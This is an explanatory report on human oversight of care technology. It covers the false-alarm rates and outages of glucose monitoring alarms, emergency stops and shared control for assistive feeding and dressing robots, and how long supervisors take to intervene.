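Suppose an alarm catches 95% of dangerous lows and sounds falsely on 5% of the other nights. In the table, these invented figures stay fixed and only the frequency of the lows varies.

| Dangerous lows per 1,000 nights | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
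| 50 | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With ten dangerous lows in 1,000 nights, the parents get up about 60 times, about 50 of them for false alarms. The detector is as good as it was in the first row, but there are far more safe nights on which it can give a false alarm.

*Continuous Glucose Monitoring in the Management of Neonates With Persistent Hypoglycemia* compares sensor readings with blood tests in 14 babies. Of 1,254 paired readings, 22 were true lows. The sensor caught 13 of them and correctly identified 94% of the normal readings, but only 15% of its low readings were true. The formula gives the same result, with 13 true lows and about 74 false ones.

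If that sensor had caught all 22 lows, the share of its alarms that were real would have risen only to 23%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 6% to 1% would have raised the share to just over half, even if the sensor still missed nine lows. A manufacturer who wants parents to believe an alarm for a rare event should therefore reduce false alarms first, as long as this doesn't make the sensor miss more lows.

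Sensors for older users show the same pattern. *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* reports that 88% of alerts for glucose above 250 mg/dL were true. Only 55% of alerts for glucose below 70 mg/dL were true, and 12% of those for glucose below 54 mg/dL, though the 12% is based on only 42 alerts.

However, an alert that counts as false can still reflect low glucose. If the alarm is set to 54 and the child's glucose is 60, the alert is false but the child still needs attention. In *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Adults*, only 51% of alerts from arm sensors set to 55 were true by the strict standard, but glucose was below 70, which is still low, for about 91% of them.

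Better automation makes low glucose rarer, which lowers the share of alarms that are true. In Ware and colleagues' trial, the typical child's glucose was below 70 for 4.6% of the night without automation and 2.8% with it. If the hypothetical detector above checked each reading separately, the share of true alarms would fall from 48% to 35%, so parents would have less reason to believe an alarm even though their child was safer.

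### False readings at night

Lying on a glucose sensor can squeeze the fluid around it and produce a falsely low reading. This can set off an alarm that wakes parents while the child is sleeping peacefully. It can also affect insulin dosing, because the dosing algorithm uses the same reading as the alarm.

*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) reports on one ten-year-old over 14 days. Pressure on the sensor produced false lows, the algorithm suspended insulin, and the child's glucose then rose too high. Adults made 18 manual corrections and had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights. Altnickel selected this case, so it can't establish how common the problem is, but it illustrates why a parent sometimes needs a finger-prick test, which doesn't depend on the sensor.

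Evidence about parents' sleep is mixed. The review *Closed-loop therapy* concludes that automated systems reduce the fear of low glucose and may improve sleep. In the LENNY follow-up, the children's glucose was well controlled at night, but parents in the two groups averaged 5.1 and 5.7 on a standard sleep questionnaire, where scores above 5 indicate disturbed sleep. Every child in the follow-up used automation, so the scores can't show whether the parents would have slept worse without it.

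*Fear of hypoglycemia and sleep in children with type 1 diabetes* compared two insulin pump setups. One paired a pump with a glucose sensor that the family scans, and the other used a pump with Medtronic's SmartGuard feature, which can suspend insulin automatically. Parents averaged about 16 night-time awakenings and 0.6 trips out of bed with either setup, so automatic suspension did not measurably reduce how often they woke.

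### How people respond to too many alarms

Giza and colleagues define alarm fatigue as responding inadequately to alarms, or turning them off, after frequent false or unnecessary ones. They cite an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when the sensor alarm went off repeatedly.

The largest recent survey covers adults who manage their own diabetes. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) asked 838 of them about their devices. Among users of automated insulin delivery, 49% had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of people who had only a sensor. Users of automated delivery were also more likely to ignore alarms often or always (36% compared with 20%).

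Some of this may be sensible, since a person can reasonably wait to see whether the pump has fixed the problem by cutting the insulin. Only 18% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and those most annoyed by alarms may have been the most likely to take part. The survey also relies on what people say they do. Device logs could show how long they actually took to treat low blood sugar, and whether they got slower after a run of false alarms.

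False alarms could delay a parent's response. A father who has learned that five out of six alarms are false may wait for the alarm to repeat before getting out of bed. If it repeats every five minutes and he waits for three repeats, a real low has 15 more minutes to develop. Other people respond too strongly to lows. About a third of the automated-delivery users in Everett and colleagues' survey said they often or always overcorrected them, for example by eating when they could have adjusted their insulin.

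According to Giza and colleagues, some clinicians advise setting the low alarm very low so that it rarely sounds without cause, while others prefer a higher value that gives more warning. A higher setting seems wiser for a toddler, who can't describe the symptoms, if the parents can bear the extra alarms. Another option is to sound the alarm only after three consecutive readings beyond the limit. That would prevent many alarms caused by brief false lows, but with readings every five minutes it would also delay every genuine alarm by ten minutes.

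Some false alarms interrupt treatment. In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that could wrongly detect a blockage. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026) explains that the pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. The notice does not include the number of children injured.

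Suspending delivery makes sense if the tube is blocked, because the insulin isn't getting through. When the alarm is false, the suspension itself stops insulin from reaching the child. If a parent sleeps through the alarm, the child is left without insulin and has no long-acting dose to fall back on, because pumps use only rapid-acting insulin. A device should not depend on a prompt human response to resume a treatment that the child cannot safely go without for a night.

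### When the alarm does not get through

The Dexcom Follow service failed over the Thanksgiving weekend in 2019. MedTech Dive reported that the children's monitors kept working, but parents and other caregivers lost the readings and alerts on their phones. Mukherjee (2019), in *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout*, quotes a parent who woke at 6 a.m. to find that the app had gone down without sending "a single 'no data' notification". The parent's son had gone unwatched since 1 a.m.

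Dexcom posted one of its first public updates on Facebook at 8:03 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday, hours after the failure began. Parents who were asleep or did not follow the company on Facebook had no reason to look. Dexcom blamed a server overload caused by a large backlog, and said late on Monday that the service was nearly back to normal (MedTech Dive, 2019). Mukherjee found no reports of serious harm. The company's chief executive later apologised publicly (Crotti, 2019, *Dexcom CEO apologizes for remote monitoring outage*).

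A partial failure in January 2023 was harder to spot. According to IsDown's *Outage in Dexcom* (2023), a copy of Dexcom's status notice, Follow showed live readings when open, but its alerts were arriving at least two hours late. A parent who opened the app at bedtime would have seen a current reading and gone to sleep reassured. Follow's alerts were interrupted again for some customers on 5 December 2025, according to IsDown (2025).

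Alarms can also fail at the speaker. In 2025, Dexcom recalled handheld receivers whose speakers might not sound when glucose was dangerously high or low. MedTech Dive (2025) reported that more than 700,000 had been distributed worldwide. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* lists at least 56 injuries and no deaths. The FDA advises owners to test the speaker whenever they charge the receiver, but cautions that a speaker that beeps may still fail later without warning.

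A phone can fail to sound an alert even when its speaker works. The FDA (2025) warned of missed alerts after people turned on "do not disturb", connected wireless earphones or installed a system update that the medical app did not support. Apps that go unused for a while can also enter a "deep sleep". The agency recommends checking the alert settings at least once a month, and again after any update or new accessory. This is good advice, but parents are unlikely to think of connecting earphones as a change to their child's medical equipment, so they may not check the settings.

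Faults in alarm parts can stop the treatment. Faulty speaker wiring in Tandem's t:slim X2 pump can trigger an error that halts insulin delivery, and HCAM's *FDA Alert* lists 59 reported injuries. On Tandem's smaller Mobi pump, some software versions could wrongly detect a fault in the motor that vibrates for alerts, and the FDA told affected users to switch to their backup method of delivering insulin. Engineers may reasonably want a pump to stop when it can no longer alert anyone. For insulin, though, continuing at a low preset rate with a loud warning on a second device would often be safer.

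### Telling silence from safety

A parent hears nothing whether the child is well or the server is down, so they can't tell from the silence if the alarm is working. If dangerous lows occur on ten nights in 1,000 and a working alarm catches 95% of them, about one silent night in 1,900 includes a dangerous low. If the alarm is dead, every night is silent and one in 100 includes a low, so the risk on a silent night is about 19 times higher.

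A failure that silences the phone's alarms is harder to notice when alarms are rare. Parents who usually hear several a day will soon wonder why the phone has gone quiet, while those whose child's condition is well controlled may not notice for weeks. The one advantage of nuisance alarms is that they regularly confirm the speaker works.

A regular "still connected" signal, which engineers call a heartbeat, does the same job without waking anyone. The child's device sends a short message every few minutes, and the parent's phone sounds an alarm if the messages stop. The phone has to time the messages itself, because a failed server can't be relied on to send a warning. Dexcom has not explained why the parent in 2019 did not get a "no data" notification, but a warning that had to come through the overloaded servers could easily have been lost.

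The designer then has to decide how many missing messages should trigger the alarm. Suppose the device sends one every five minutes, or 288 a day, and 2% get lost at random. An alarm after one missing message would sound falsely about six times a day. Waiting for two in a row cuts this to about once every nine days. Waiting for three cuts it to less than once a year, but the parents then learn of a real failure only after about 15 minutes. In practice, messages tend to get lost in batches, for instance when a child leaves a phone in another room, so families would get more false alarms than this.

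A heartbeat also has to follow the same path as the alarm. In January 2023, a heartbeat that tested only the flow of readings would have missed the fault, because the readings were arriving but the alerts were late. The best check is a complete test alert that sounds on the parent's phone and that the parent confirms with a tap. Most families would tolerate one a day, just before bedtime, and it would also catch a muted phone or a dead speaker. The phone could still fail later, so the heartbeat has to continue through the night.

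Neither check can show that someone will treat the child. The parents in Ware and colleagues' trial had a working alarm and acknowledged it for three hours. A safer system would take an acknowledgement only as evidence that somebody is awake and would keep monitoring the child's glucose. If glucose had not begun to rise after, say, 20 minutes, the system could call a grandparent or neighbour who has a key and knows where the family keeps the juice.

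## When the person being helped is also the supervisor

Parents supervise a young child's insulin pump because the child cannot. Many adults who need a robot to feed or dress them can't use their arms but understand what the robot is doing. They usually control it themselves while a carer stands by. They are well placed to notice that a fork is coming in too high or that a sleeve is pulling. But when something goes wrong, a mouth full of food or an arm stuck in a shirt may make it hard for them to respond.

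Most of the evidence concerns feeding. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) reviewed 87 papers on mobile robots and robot arms that help disabled or older people. It found little work on dressing and bathing compared with the need, and none on getting out of bed. Half of the papers had no disabled participants.

### One bite, step by step

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe a robot arm that holds a fork and can be mounted on a wheelchair or a table. The user controls it through a web app on their own phone, tablet or laptop. Each bite has five steps:

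1. Choosing the bite. The arm holds a camera above the plate, and the user selects a piece of food in the live picture. The software suggests three outlines, with a dot to show roughly where the fork will go in. The user accepts one or tries again.
2. Picking it up. The fork stabs the food and the arm moves to a resting position. The app shows how much of the movement is complete, and the user can pause it. If the fork comes up empty, the user sends it back to the plate.
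3. Approaching. The arm moves to a position where the camera can see the user's face. Once the software has found the face, the user confirms, and the fork moves towards the mouth in a straight line.
4. Transferring the food. The fork stops at a distance that the user has chosen, and the user leans forward to take the bite.
5. Withdrawing. The user tells the arm to move away, and it backs off in a straight line before returning to the plate.

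A lock symbol appears on the screen whenever the arm will stay still until the user presses something. Users can also let the software make some of these decisions. For example, the arm can withdraw by itself after the camera has detected an empty fork for three seconds.

Some safeguards work without the user. The arm stops if the fork meets more than 1 newton of force near the face, about the weight of a small apple. It also stops if a safety program sends no "all clear" for half a second, long enough for the fork to travel 6 centimetres at its speed limit near the mouth.

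The user can pause the arm in the app, then resume, go back or steer it themselves. They can also stop it with a separate emergency button, but in the trials researchers then had to restart the software. Someone eating alone might hesitate to press the button because doing so could end the meal.

### Stopping a robot without using the hands

Six people used this robot to eat a meal outside the laboratory. Four could operate a screen by touch or with a stylus. One used voice control, and Jonathan Ko, a co-author of the study who is paralysed by a spinal cord injury, used a joystick that he moves with his mouth.

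Voice control and the mouth joystick both got in the way of eating. The man using voice control could not give commands while he was chewing or while other people were talking, so the fork often stayed in front of his face until he had finished. His phone also mistook a number he mentioned in conversation for a command. Ko clicks his joystick by sucking air through a straw, which could make him choke if he had food in his mouth. To send the robot away, he had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick.

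The emergency button therefore has to be separate from the normal controls and close to a part of the body that the person can move reliably while eating. It also needs a proper test before each meal. During one participant's meal, the arm made an unexpectedly large movement and a researcher pressed the button, but the press did not register and a second researcher had to shut down the control software. The safety program checked that the button was connected, but this did not guarantee that pressing it would work. Ko later pressed the button during a similar movement and the arm stopped at once. Another participant pressed it by accident. The team replaced a worn adapter on the button partway through the study.

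Head gestures leave the hands free, but software can misread them. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot that feeds people, gives them drinks and holds a cloth for wiping the mouth. Its users can create their own gestures. One user, Benjamin Howe, did not want the robot to react whenever he opened his mouth to speak, so he taught it to respond only after he had held his mouth open for five seconds. The software classified 83% of his recorded examples correctly. That accuracy may be enough for requesting a drink, because he can repeat the gesture, but it is far too low for an emergency stop.

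When the other user, Aimee Whitneck, leaned down to take a sip, the software wrongly registered this as the nod that meant she had finished. The robot took the drink away too soon, so she switched to a button. Howe also could not see the screen when a tool was at his mouth, and he sometimes did not know what the robot was waiting for him to do. He therefore lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access when the robot was closest to him.

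Another approach is to make the robot stop unless the user keeps doing something. *Physically Assistive Robots* describes a drinking robot that approaches only while the user keeps facing it or pressing a sensor, and guide robots that stop when the user lets go. A person who faints or looks away stops the robot without giving a command. But holding a switch or keeping the head still can be tiring over a whole meal.

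FEAST does the opposite by default. If the user presses nothing for ten seconds, the robot picks up the next bite, but it still waits for a signal before bringing food to the mouth. Whitneck extended the delay to 100 seconds when she ate with company, but still found herself watching the countdown during the conversation. *WAFFLE* (2025) goes further and uses wearable sensors to estimate when a person is ready for a bite. This could help someone who cannot give commands while chewing, but a wrong estimate could bring the fork forward while they are coughing, so they would still need a way to stop the robot.

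### Meals outside the laboratory

An earlier feeding robot spent three days in one man's home, where he controlled it with a head tracker, according to *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019). The newer trials show more clearly how much help such robots still need.

| Trial | Participants and setting | Food picked up successfully | Food delivered successfully | Researcher interventions |
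|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanavati and colleagues, first study | Six people, one meal each, in a cafeteria, offices and conference rooms | 65% to 88% of attempts | 94% for one person, 100% for the others | 24 |
| Nanavati and colleagues, second study | Ko at home, ten meals in five days | At least 80% without manual steering in five meals | At least 80% without manual steering in six meals | No total given |
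| Jenamani and colleagues | Howe and Whitneck at home, six meals during a five-day study | 89% on average | 93% on average | 18 |

In the first study, the six participants ate 137 bites, and researchers intervened about once every six bites to move plates, straighten the fork or restart software. The participants solved another 47 problems themselves, often by pressing "retry" or choosing the food again. Being able to take control clearly helped, but at home a carer would have had to deal with the problems the researchers fixed, and might not know how to restart a force sensor.

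The success rates also need careful interpretation, because a fork that misses a strawberry wastes time, while one that approaches the wrong part of the face could injure someone. Ko's robot sometimes had trouble finding his face because of the lighting, and once mistook reflections on his forehead for a face until a carer put a cap on him. When he did not trust the robot to approach by itself, he steered it. He eventually adjusted the resting position so that he could bring the fork to his mouth by pressing one button.

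An occupational therapist judged that the robot had reduced Ko's need for help at meals from full dependence to a carer on standby. This is a considerable change for one person over five days, although researchers set up the robot and monitored its software throughout. Howe and Whitneck also had researchers with them, and all three had helped to develop the robots they tested, so new users would probably need more help.

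Cost is another obstacle. Nanavati and colleagues estimate that their system costs about $50,000, compared with less than $10,000 for two commercial feeding robots with simpler, more fixed movements. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists complexity and limited adaptability as further barriers.

### Control against speed and success

Ko often divided a single movement with the robot. He let it bring the fork above the food, paused it and steered the rest of the way. In shared control, by contrast, the person and the machine both contribute to the same movement or task at the same time. One common method blends their commands:

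Movement = *α* × person's command + (1 − *α*) × machine's command

Here *α* is the person's share of control, between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.8, the machine mainly smooths out the person's steering. If it is 0.3, the machine does most of the steering.

Blending can be dangerous when the person and the machine disagree. Suppose *α* is 0.3 and the machine is moving a fork towards the person's face at 5 centimetres a second. If the person steers it away at the same speed, the fork still moves towards their face at 2 centimetres a second, because their command counts for less than the machine's. A command to stop or back away should therefore override the blend.

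Even a user who gains speed from shared control may not want it. *SAPS* (2026) tested several ways of combining a person's steering with a pretrained robot model. Its case study participant was a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who was already an expert at steering robots. With a real robot, he was 15.5% faster under shared control and just as successful, but he found it more work and preferred steering by himself. In simulation, two of the shared methods also reduced his workload, but he still preferred to steer by himself.

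This is only one man's preference, and his skill may explain much of it. A beginner has more to gain from the machine's help. *SAPS* suggests that training might make shared control less demanding even for experts.

Ko reached a similar view about eating. He said that taking three times as long was worthwhile because "I'm not going to be frustrated while I eat". But four of the other participants in the first study ranked speed as the most important thing to improve. Typical bites took between one minute and almost two and a half minutes. In a video of a carer feeding another member of the research team, the carer took one to three seconds to bring each bite, and chewing took about 15 seconds.

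People also want control over different things. Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 disabled people. One wanted the robot to choose the food during social meals, and another said that pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen felt like losing control. A system that lets users choose which decisions to make themselves seems better than one that gives everyone as much control as possible.

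Robots that move around the home can divide the work in a similar way. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for people with limited use of their limbs. The robot positions itself in front of an object, and the user takes over for the more delicate work. The user doesn't have to steer it across the room, which can be mentally tiring. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports a longer home trial in which wearable muscle sensors let people control a robot using paralysed parts of the body. It notes that few assistive robots have been used repeatedly at home, and that failures have few consequences in a laboratory.

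### When stopping is not safe

A feeding robot that stops with the fork outside the mouth is usually harmless. One participant forgot that she had to send the fork away and left it at her mouth for about a minute while she talked. If the fork had been in her mouth, a rigid arm could have hurt her when she turned her head.

Some people cannot lean forward, so they need the robot to place food inside their mouth. Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues* explains that muscle spasms can occur while the utensil is in the mouth. The person may be unable to press a button during a spasm, and even if the arm stopped, their head could still move against it.

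Designers have four main choices for the fallback state, and each can cause harm. The risks in this table follow from the mechanics and are not based on injury data.

| Fallback state | Utensil in the mouth | Arm in a sleeve | Body partly lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | A cough or spasm pushes the mouth against the utensil | The person cannot get free, and moving may tighten the cloth | The person stays suspended and may slip or have trouble breathing |
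| Go limp | The arm's weight may drag the utensil down | The robot's weight may hang from the sleeve | The person falls |
| Retreat | The utensil pulls on the teeth if the person has bitten down | The sleeve may catch a thumb or twist the arm | The chair or bed may no longer be underneath |
| Finish the movement | The utensil goes further in | The cloth pulls harder on whatever it has caught | The lift continues despite pain or a bad position |

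During feeding inside the mouth, FEAST's arm goes partly limp, supporting its own weight but giving way when the user pushes against it. The fork also has a weak point that breaks under too much force, which disconnects the person from the robot but leaves the tip in their mouth. Someone who cannot use their hands may need a carer to remove it.

During the FEAST study, the robot arm fell once after giving Howe a drink, and another fall made the team abandon a separate meal. Jenamani and colleagues suspected voltage problems and tested the system before continuing. They report that the robot remained safe. But an arm that gives way gently still needs power, and a fallback state that depends on electricity should have a mechanical backup, especially if the robot could fall onto someone who cannot move away.

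When helping someone dress, it may be safest for the robot to release the garment first and then keep its arm still. The person would no longer be attached to the robot, although they might still need help to get out of the sleeve. Releasing would be dangerous if the robot were also supporting the person's weak arm, so the software would have to detect whether it was.

Recent dressing studies address part of this problem by making robots respond to the person's movements. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) combines camera images with force measurements and uses a controller meant to keep contact with the person safe. Participants moved their arms during dressing and rated whether the force was appropriate. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) also asked participants how freely they could move, because the robot or the garment can hold an arm back. Its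 robot covered the arm better, coped better with movement and was more comfortable than the alternatives.

That robot had a safety limit of 120 newtons at the tool, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms. Pulling on a sleeve takes more force than holding a fork near a face, so the limit can be higher than 1 newton. But 120 newtons could be painful for someone with a stiff or fragile shoulder, and the person should be able to stop the robot well before the force gets that high. Measuring how much of the arm a sleeve covers does not show how easily someone can get out of it halfway through dressing.

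A lift has even less room for error when the person is partly off the bed. It should normally hold them without power, then lower them slowly once someone has checked that the bed or chair is in place. If they are a few centimetres above a wheelchair, finishing the movement may be safer than going back. A "stop" command with the same effect at every stage would be simple to learn, but it could put the lift in the wrong fallback state at a dangerous moment.

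### When the recipient cannot keep supervising

Participants in the FEAST interviews said their preferred way of controlling a robot could change with their energy during the day, and over the years as an illness progressed. A gesture that someone can make easily at breakfast may be too hard by dinner, when they are tired. If that gesture means "stop", the robot may carry on when the person is least able to correct it. Users should be able to switch to an easier input during a meal, and to test their stop command again when they do.

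There is much less evidence about people with impaired cognition. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* (2025), Olatunji, Shim and colleagues introduced a mobile robot with an arm to twelve people aged 60 to 97, seven of whom had cognitive impairment. Participants wanted the robot to do routine tasks by itself, but also wanted to be able to overrule and stop it. This shows that people can want control even when their memory is impaired.

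The study does not show that participants could have used that control safely. It excluded people with a dementia diagnosis, and a researcher secretly steered the robot and could have prevented many of the mistakes that a supervisor would need to notice. Even Howe and Whitneck, who knew their robot well, often forgot which gesture it was waiting for. Someone with a serious memory problem may need a carer to confirm each approach by the robot, while still being able to refuse by turning away or closing their mouth.

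Loss of speech is easier to plan for, because a button, muscle sensor or head movement can replace a spoken command. Sudden loss of speech is harder, because a person who relies on voice control cannot call out while choking, and a spasm could prevent them from using their other controls too. An input that needs the mouth should never be the only way to stop a feeding robot.

A three-year-old may press a large button because it is fun, or fail to press it when frightened. These feeding trials involved only adults, so they provide no basis for making a young child the only supervisor. A parent could hold a switch that allows the robot to approach and let go when the child turns away, so that the child could refuse without having to understand the robot.

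### Who else should be able to stop it

Tyler Schrenk helped design the feeding robot that Ko later used, but died before the planned trial in his home. He had long refused to let anyone except his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". A carer who can overrule the user's every choice may therefore defeat the robot's purpose, even if the food arrives safely.

The disability-rights case for user control rests partly on the social model of disability, which, according to *Physically Assistive Robots*, locates disability in the mismatch between people's abilities and their surroundings. On this view, a good robot removes a barrier and leaves the person to decide what to eat, how fast and with how much risk, as other adults do at every meal. Requiring a supervisor for everyone who cannot lift a fork would treat a physical impairment as an inability to make these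 decisions.

A second person should be nearby for clinical reasons, because the recipient may become unable to act with very little warning. Stopping the robot also does not clear a blocked airway, so someone with a known swallowing problem may need a person nearby whether a robot or a human carer holds the fork. A second person can also help if the equipment fails. When the button failed during the first study, a second person was able to stop the robot another way.

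These arguments are partly about different jobs. A carer can be close enough to help with choking without controlling the next bite. A second stop button can let the carer prevent an injury, while only the recipient can choose the food or restart the robot. The carer must also know what the robot will do when it stops, particularly if it is holding or lifting the person.

Supervision by a carer can still conflict with a person's wish for privacy and time alone. One of Ko's goals was to eat while his carer did other work, and he managed it while she did the laundry. If she had needed to watch every bite, he would have lost some of the independence he wanted and she would have saved little time. An adult who understands the risk and can reliably stop the robot should be able to choose to eat without a second supervisor. The case for a second supervisor is much stronger when the person cannot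 understand the risk, has no reliable way to stop the robot or needs it to put food inside their mouth.

People whose abilities change could agree in advance on when a carer may take over. Researchers in the feeding trials could intervene if the participant asked, the robot behaved unexpectedly or dangerously, or the participant was visibly distressed. The last condition needs particular care at home, where a carer may want to take the fork after a strawberry has fallen off it three times, when the person eating would rather try again.

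## How long an intervention takes

A carer who is ready and willing to stop a robot may still be too slow. The feeding robot that Ko used can move at up to 12 centimetres a second near the mouth, so it can cover the last 5 centimetres in about 0.4 seconds. Hardly anyone can spot a problem and press a button in that time. Other arrangements allow far longer. Alan's doctors, for example, have 15 minutes to rate a chatbot's message.

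Intervention latency is the time it takes for a problem to become visible, for the supervisor to notice it and decide to act, for the signal to reach the machine, and for the machine to stop. Few researchers have timed these steps in care settings, so most of the figures below come from cars, remote driving and robot arms.

### Seeing the problem and deciding to act

Sometimes a system requests help too late for anyone to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations their steering software could not handle. One car alerted the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other did so 0.47 seconds before. A care robot that calls for help only after losing sight of someone's face would have the same fault.

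People who watch a robot directly can react sooner, because they may see a mistake coming. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) examined people's faces while a robot made mistakes. On average they reacted 0.02 seconds before the mistake began, but the standard deviation was 2.2 seconds, so some were a couple of seconds early and others a couple of seconds late. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study had less than three minutes of footage of these reactions.

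There is much more evidence about drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car signals them to. This time is measured up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one large set of studies, the average time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Data from four manufacturers gave averages of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, so a system designed for the average time leaves them too little.

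These drivers received an alert and had a steering wheel in front of them. A therapist often has to notice the problem without an alert and then decide how to respond, which probably takes longer. Within two seconds, the Plymouth teacher could tell her robot to wait, but she was answering a prompt on a tablet.

A remote supervisor who has been doing something else also has to work out what is happening. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the positions, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. In simulators, people took about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to start driving. Stopping a robot requires less understanding than driving a car, so a remote carer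 might manage it sooner. But a carer who sees an older man on the floor still has to work out whether he has fallen or is doing his exercises.

Even a supervisor with nothing else to do may hesitate. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes dancers moving with robot arms while other people stood by with red stop buttons. Twenty seconds into one 40-second video, a dancer drew in both arms and glanced at the button operator, and the person controlling the software stood up with a concerned noise. The operator had been watching intently with her hand over the button, but she pressed it nine seconds later, when the robot came close to the dancer's thigh. She told the researchers that she had worried about interrupting a dancer who was having a great time, and also said, "I was thinking, my God, I haven't pressed it properly."

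She may have been right to wait, since the dance was supposed to bring the robot close. But when people in an experiment know they must respond, their reaction times don't include time spent doubting whether to respond. Practising with the button would help, as would agreeing beforehand on when to press it, as AMIE's supervisors did for their chats.

Supervisors who decide faster may not be better at detecting errors. In *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, Valiton, Baez and colleagues asked 14 people, mostly engineering students, to supervise a nursing robot through its cameras as it sorted cups. Participants had to approve or reject each action while answering sums aloud. When software aimed the robot's hand camera for them, they decided faster but detected errors no better. When the software also chose which camera they saw, they became less confident in their judgements.

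### What the connection adds

A remote supervisor sees events after a delay, and the supervisor's commands take more time to reach the robot. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both delays with a remotely operated car on commercial mobile networks in Luxembourg. An event in front of the camera took about 200 milliseconds to appear on the driver's screen. After the driver began to turn the remote steering wheel, the wheel in the car took about 300 milliseconds to follow, which brought the total delay to about half a second.

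The network accounted for only about 25 of those 500 milliseconds. The researchers attribute about 120 milliseconds to the camera and 270 to the car's steering, although they estimated both by subtracting the delays they could measure from the total. Switching from 4G to 5G saved 10 to 20 milliseconds. The car was parked, and the network delay could be much longer in a moving vehicle with a patchy signal. Still, a care provider who wants faster remote supervision should test the camera before paying for a better connection.

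Two other remote-driving projects found similar video delays, about 202 milliseconds in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) and mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). These figures should apply fairly well to home robots, which also have to capture, compress and display video. The steering delay applies less well, because a stop command doesn't have to turn a wheel.

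A low figure for network delay can make a system seem faster than it is. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) reports that sending a command to the robot and receiving its acknowledgement typically took 9 milliseconds in total, but the researchers did not measure the delay in the operator's video. They also had a second experimenter ready to step in if the robot hit a wall hard enough to damage itself.

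Longer delays are tolerable if the machine waits for the operator, but they matter much more if it keeps moving until somebody stops it. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) tested a robot that steers a guidewire, the thin wire doctors pass through blood vessels. Over a real remote connection, the typical one-way delay was 8.6 milliseconds for commands and 16.8 for video. On the worst simulated network, the delays were 392 and 523 milliseconds, or nearly a second in all. Only one attempt with this robot failed, which the researchers blamed on a malfunction.

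A machine takes time to stop after it receives the signal. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives a robot arm 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to come to rest. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) allowed 0.4 seconds for an arm to stop after losing power, but found that it stopped sooner when the motors actively held it in place.

### Experts wait longer

Experience affects when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a study from the Australian research agency CSIRO, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Each person watched four recorded runs in which the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route, and could intervene once per run by marking a place on the map for the robot to go to. The researchers set the reference time for intervening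 at 10 seconds after the robot reached the failure point and stayed stuck.

The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate participants and the five experts. The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while the experts gave it more time to recover by itself. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention. It explored more of the tunnels with help from experts or intermediates than from novices. Overall, the novices' interventions were no better than leaving the robot alone. In one of the four runs, the robot did better by itself than with human help.

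Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

Five experts are too few to show how experts in general behave. The statistical tests also appear to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

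The task had nothing to do with care, which affects what counts as good timing. A robot stuck in a tunnel loses only time, so waiting does little harm. If a robot is pulling on someone's stiff shoulder, a novice who stops it too soon causes a short delay, while an expert who gives it ten seconds to recover may allow an injury. Training for care should therefore teach people which problems they can safely watch for a while.

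### How far the robot travels before it stops

The delay matters because the robot keeps moving. If it travels at a steady speed until it brakes, then:

Stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the distance covered while braking. Doubling the speed doubles the first and quadruples the second.

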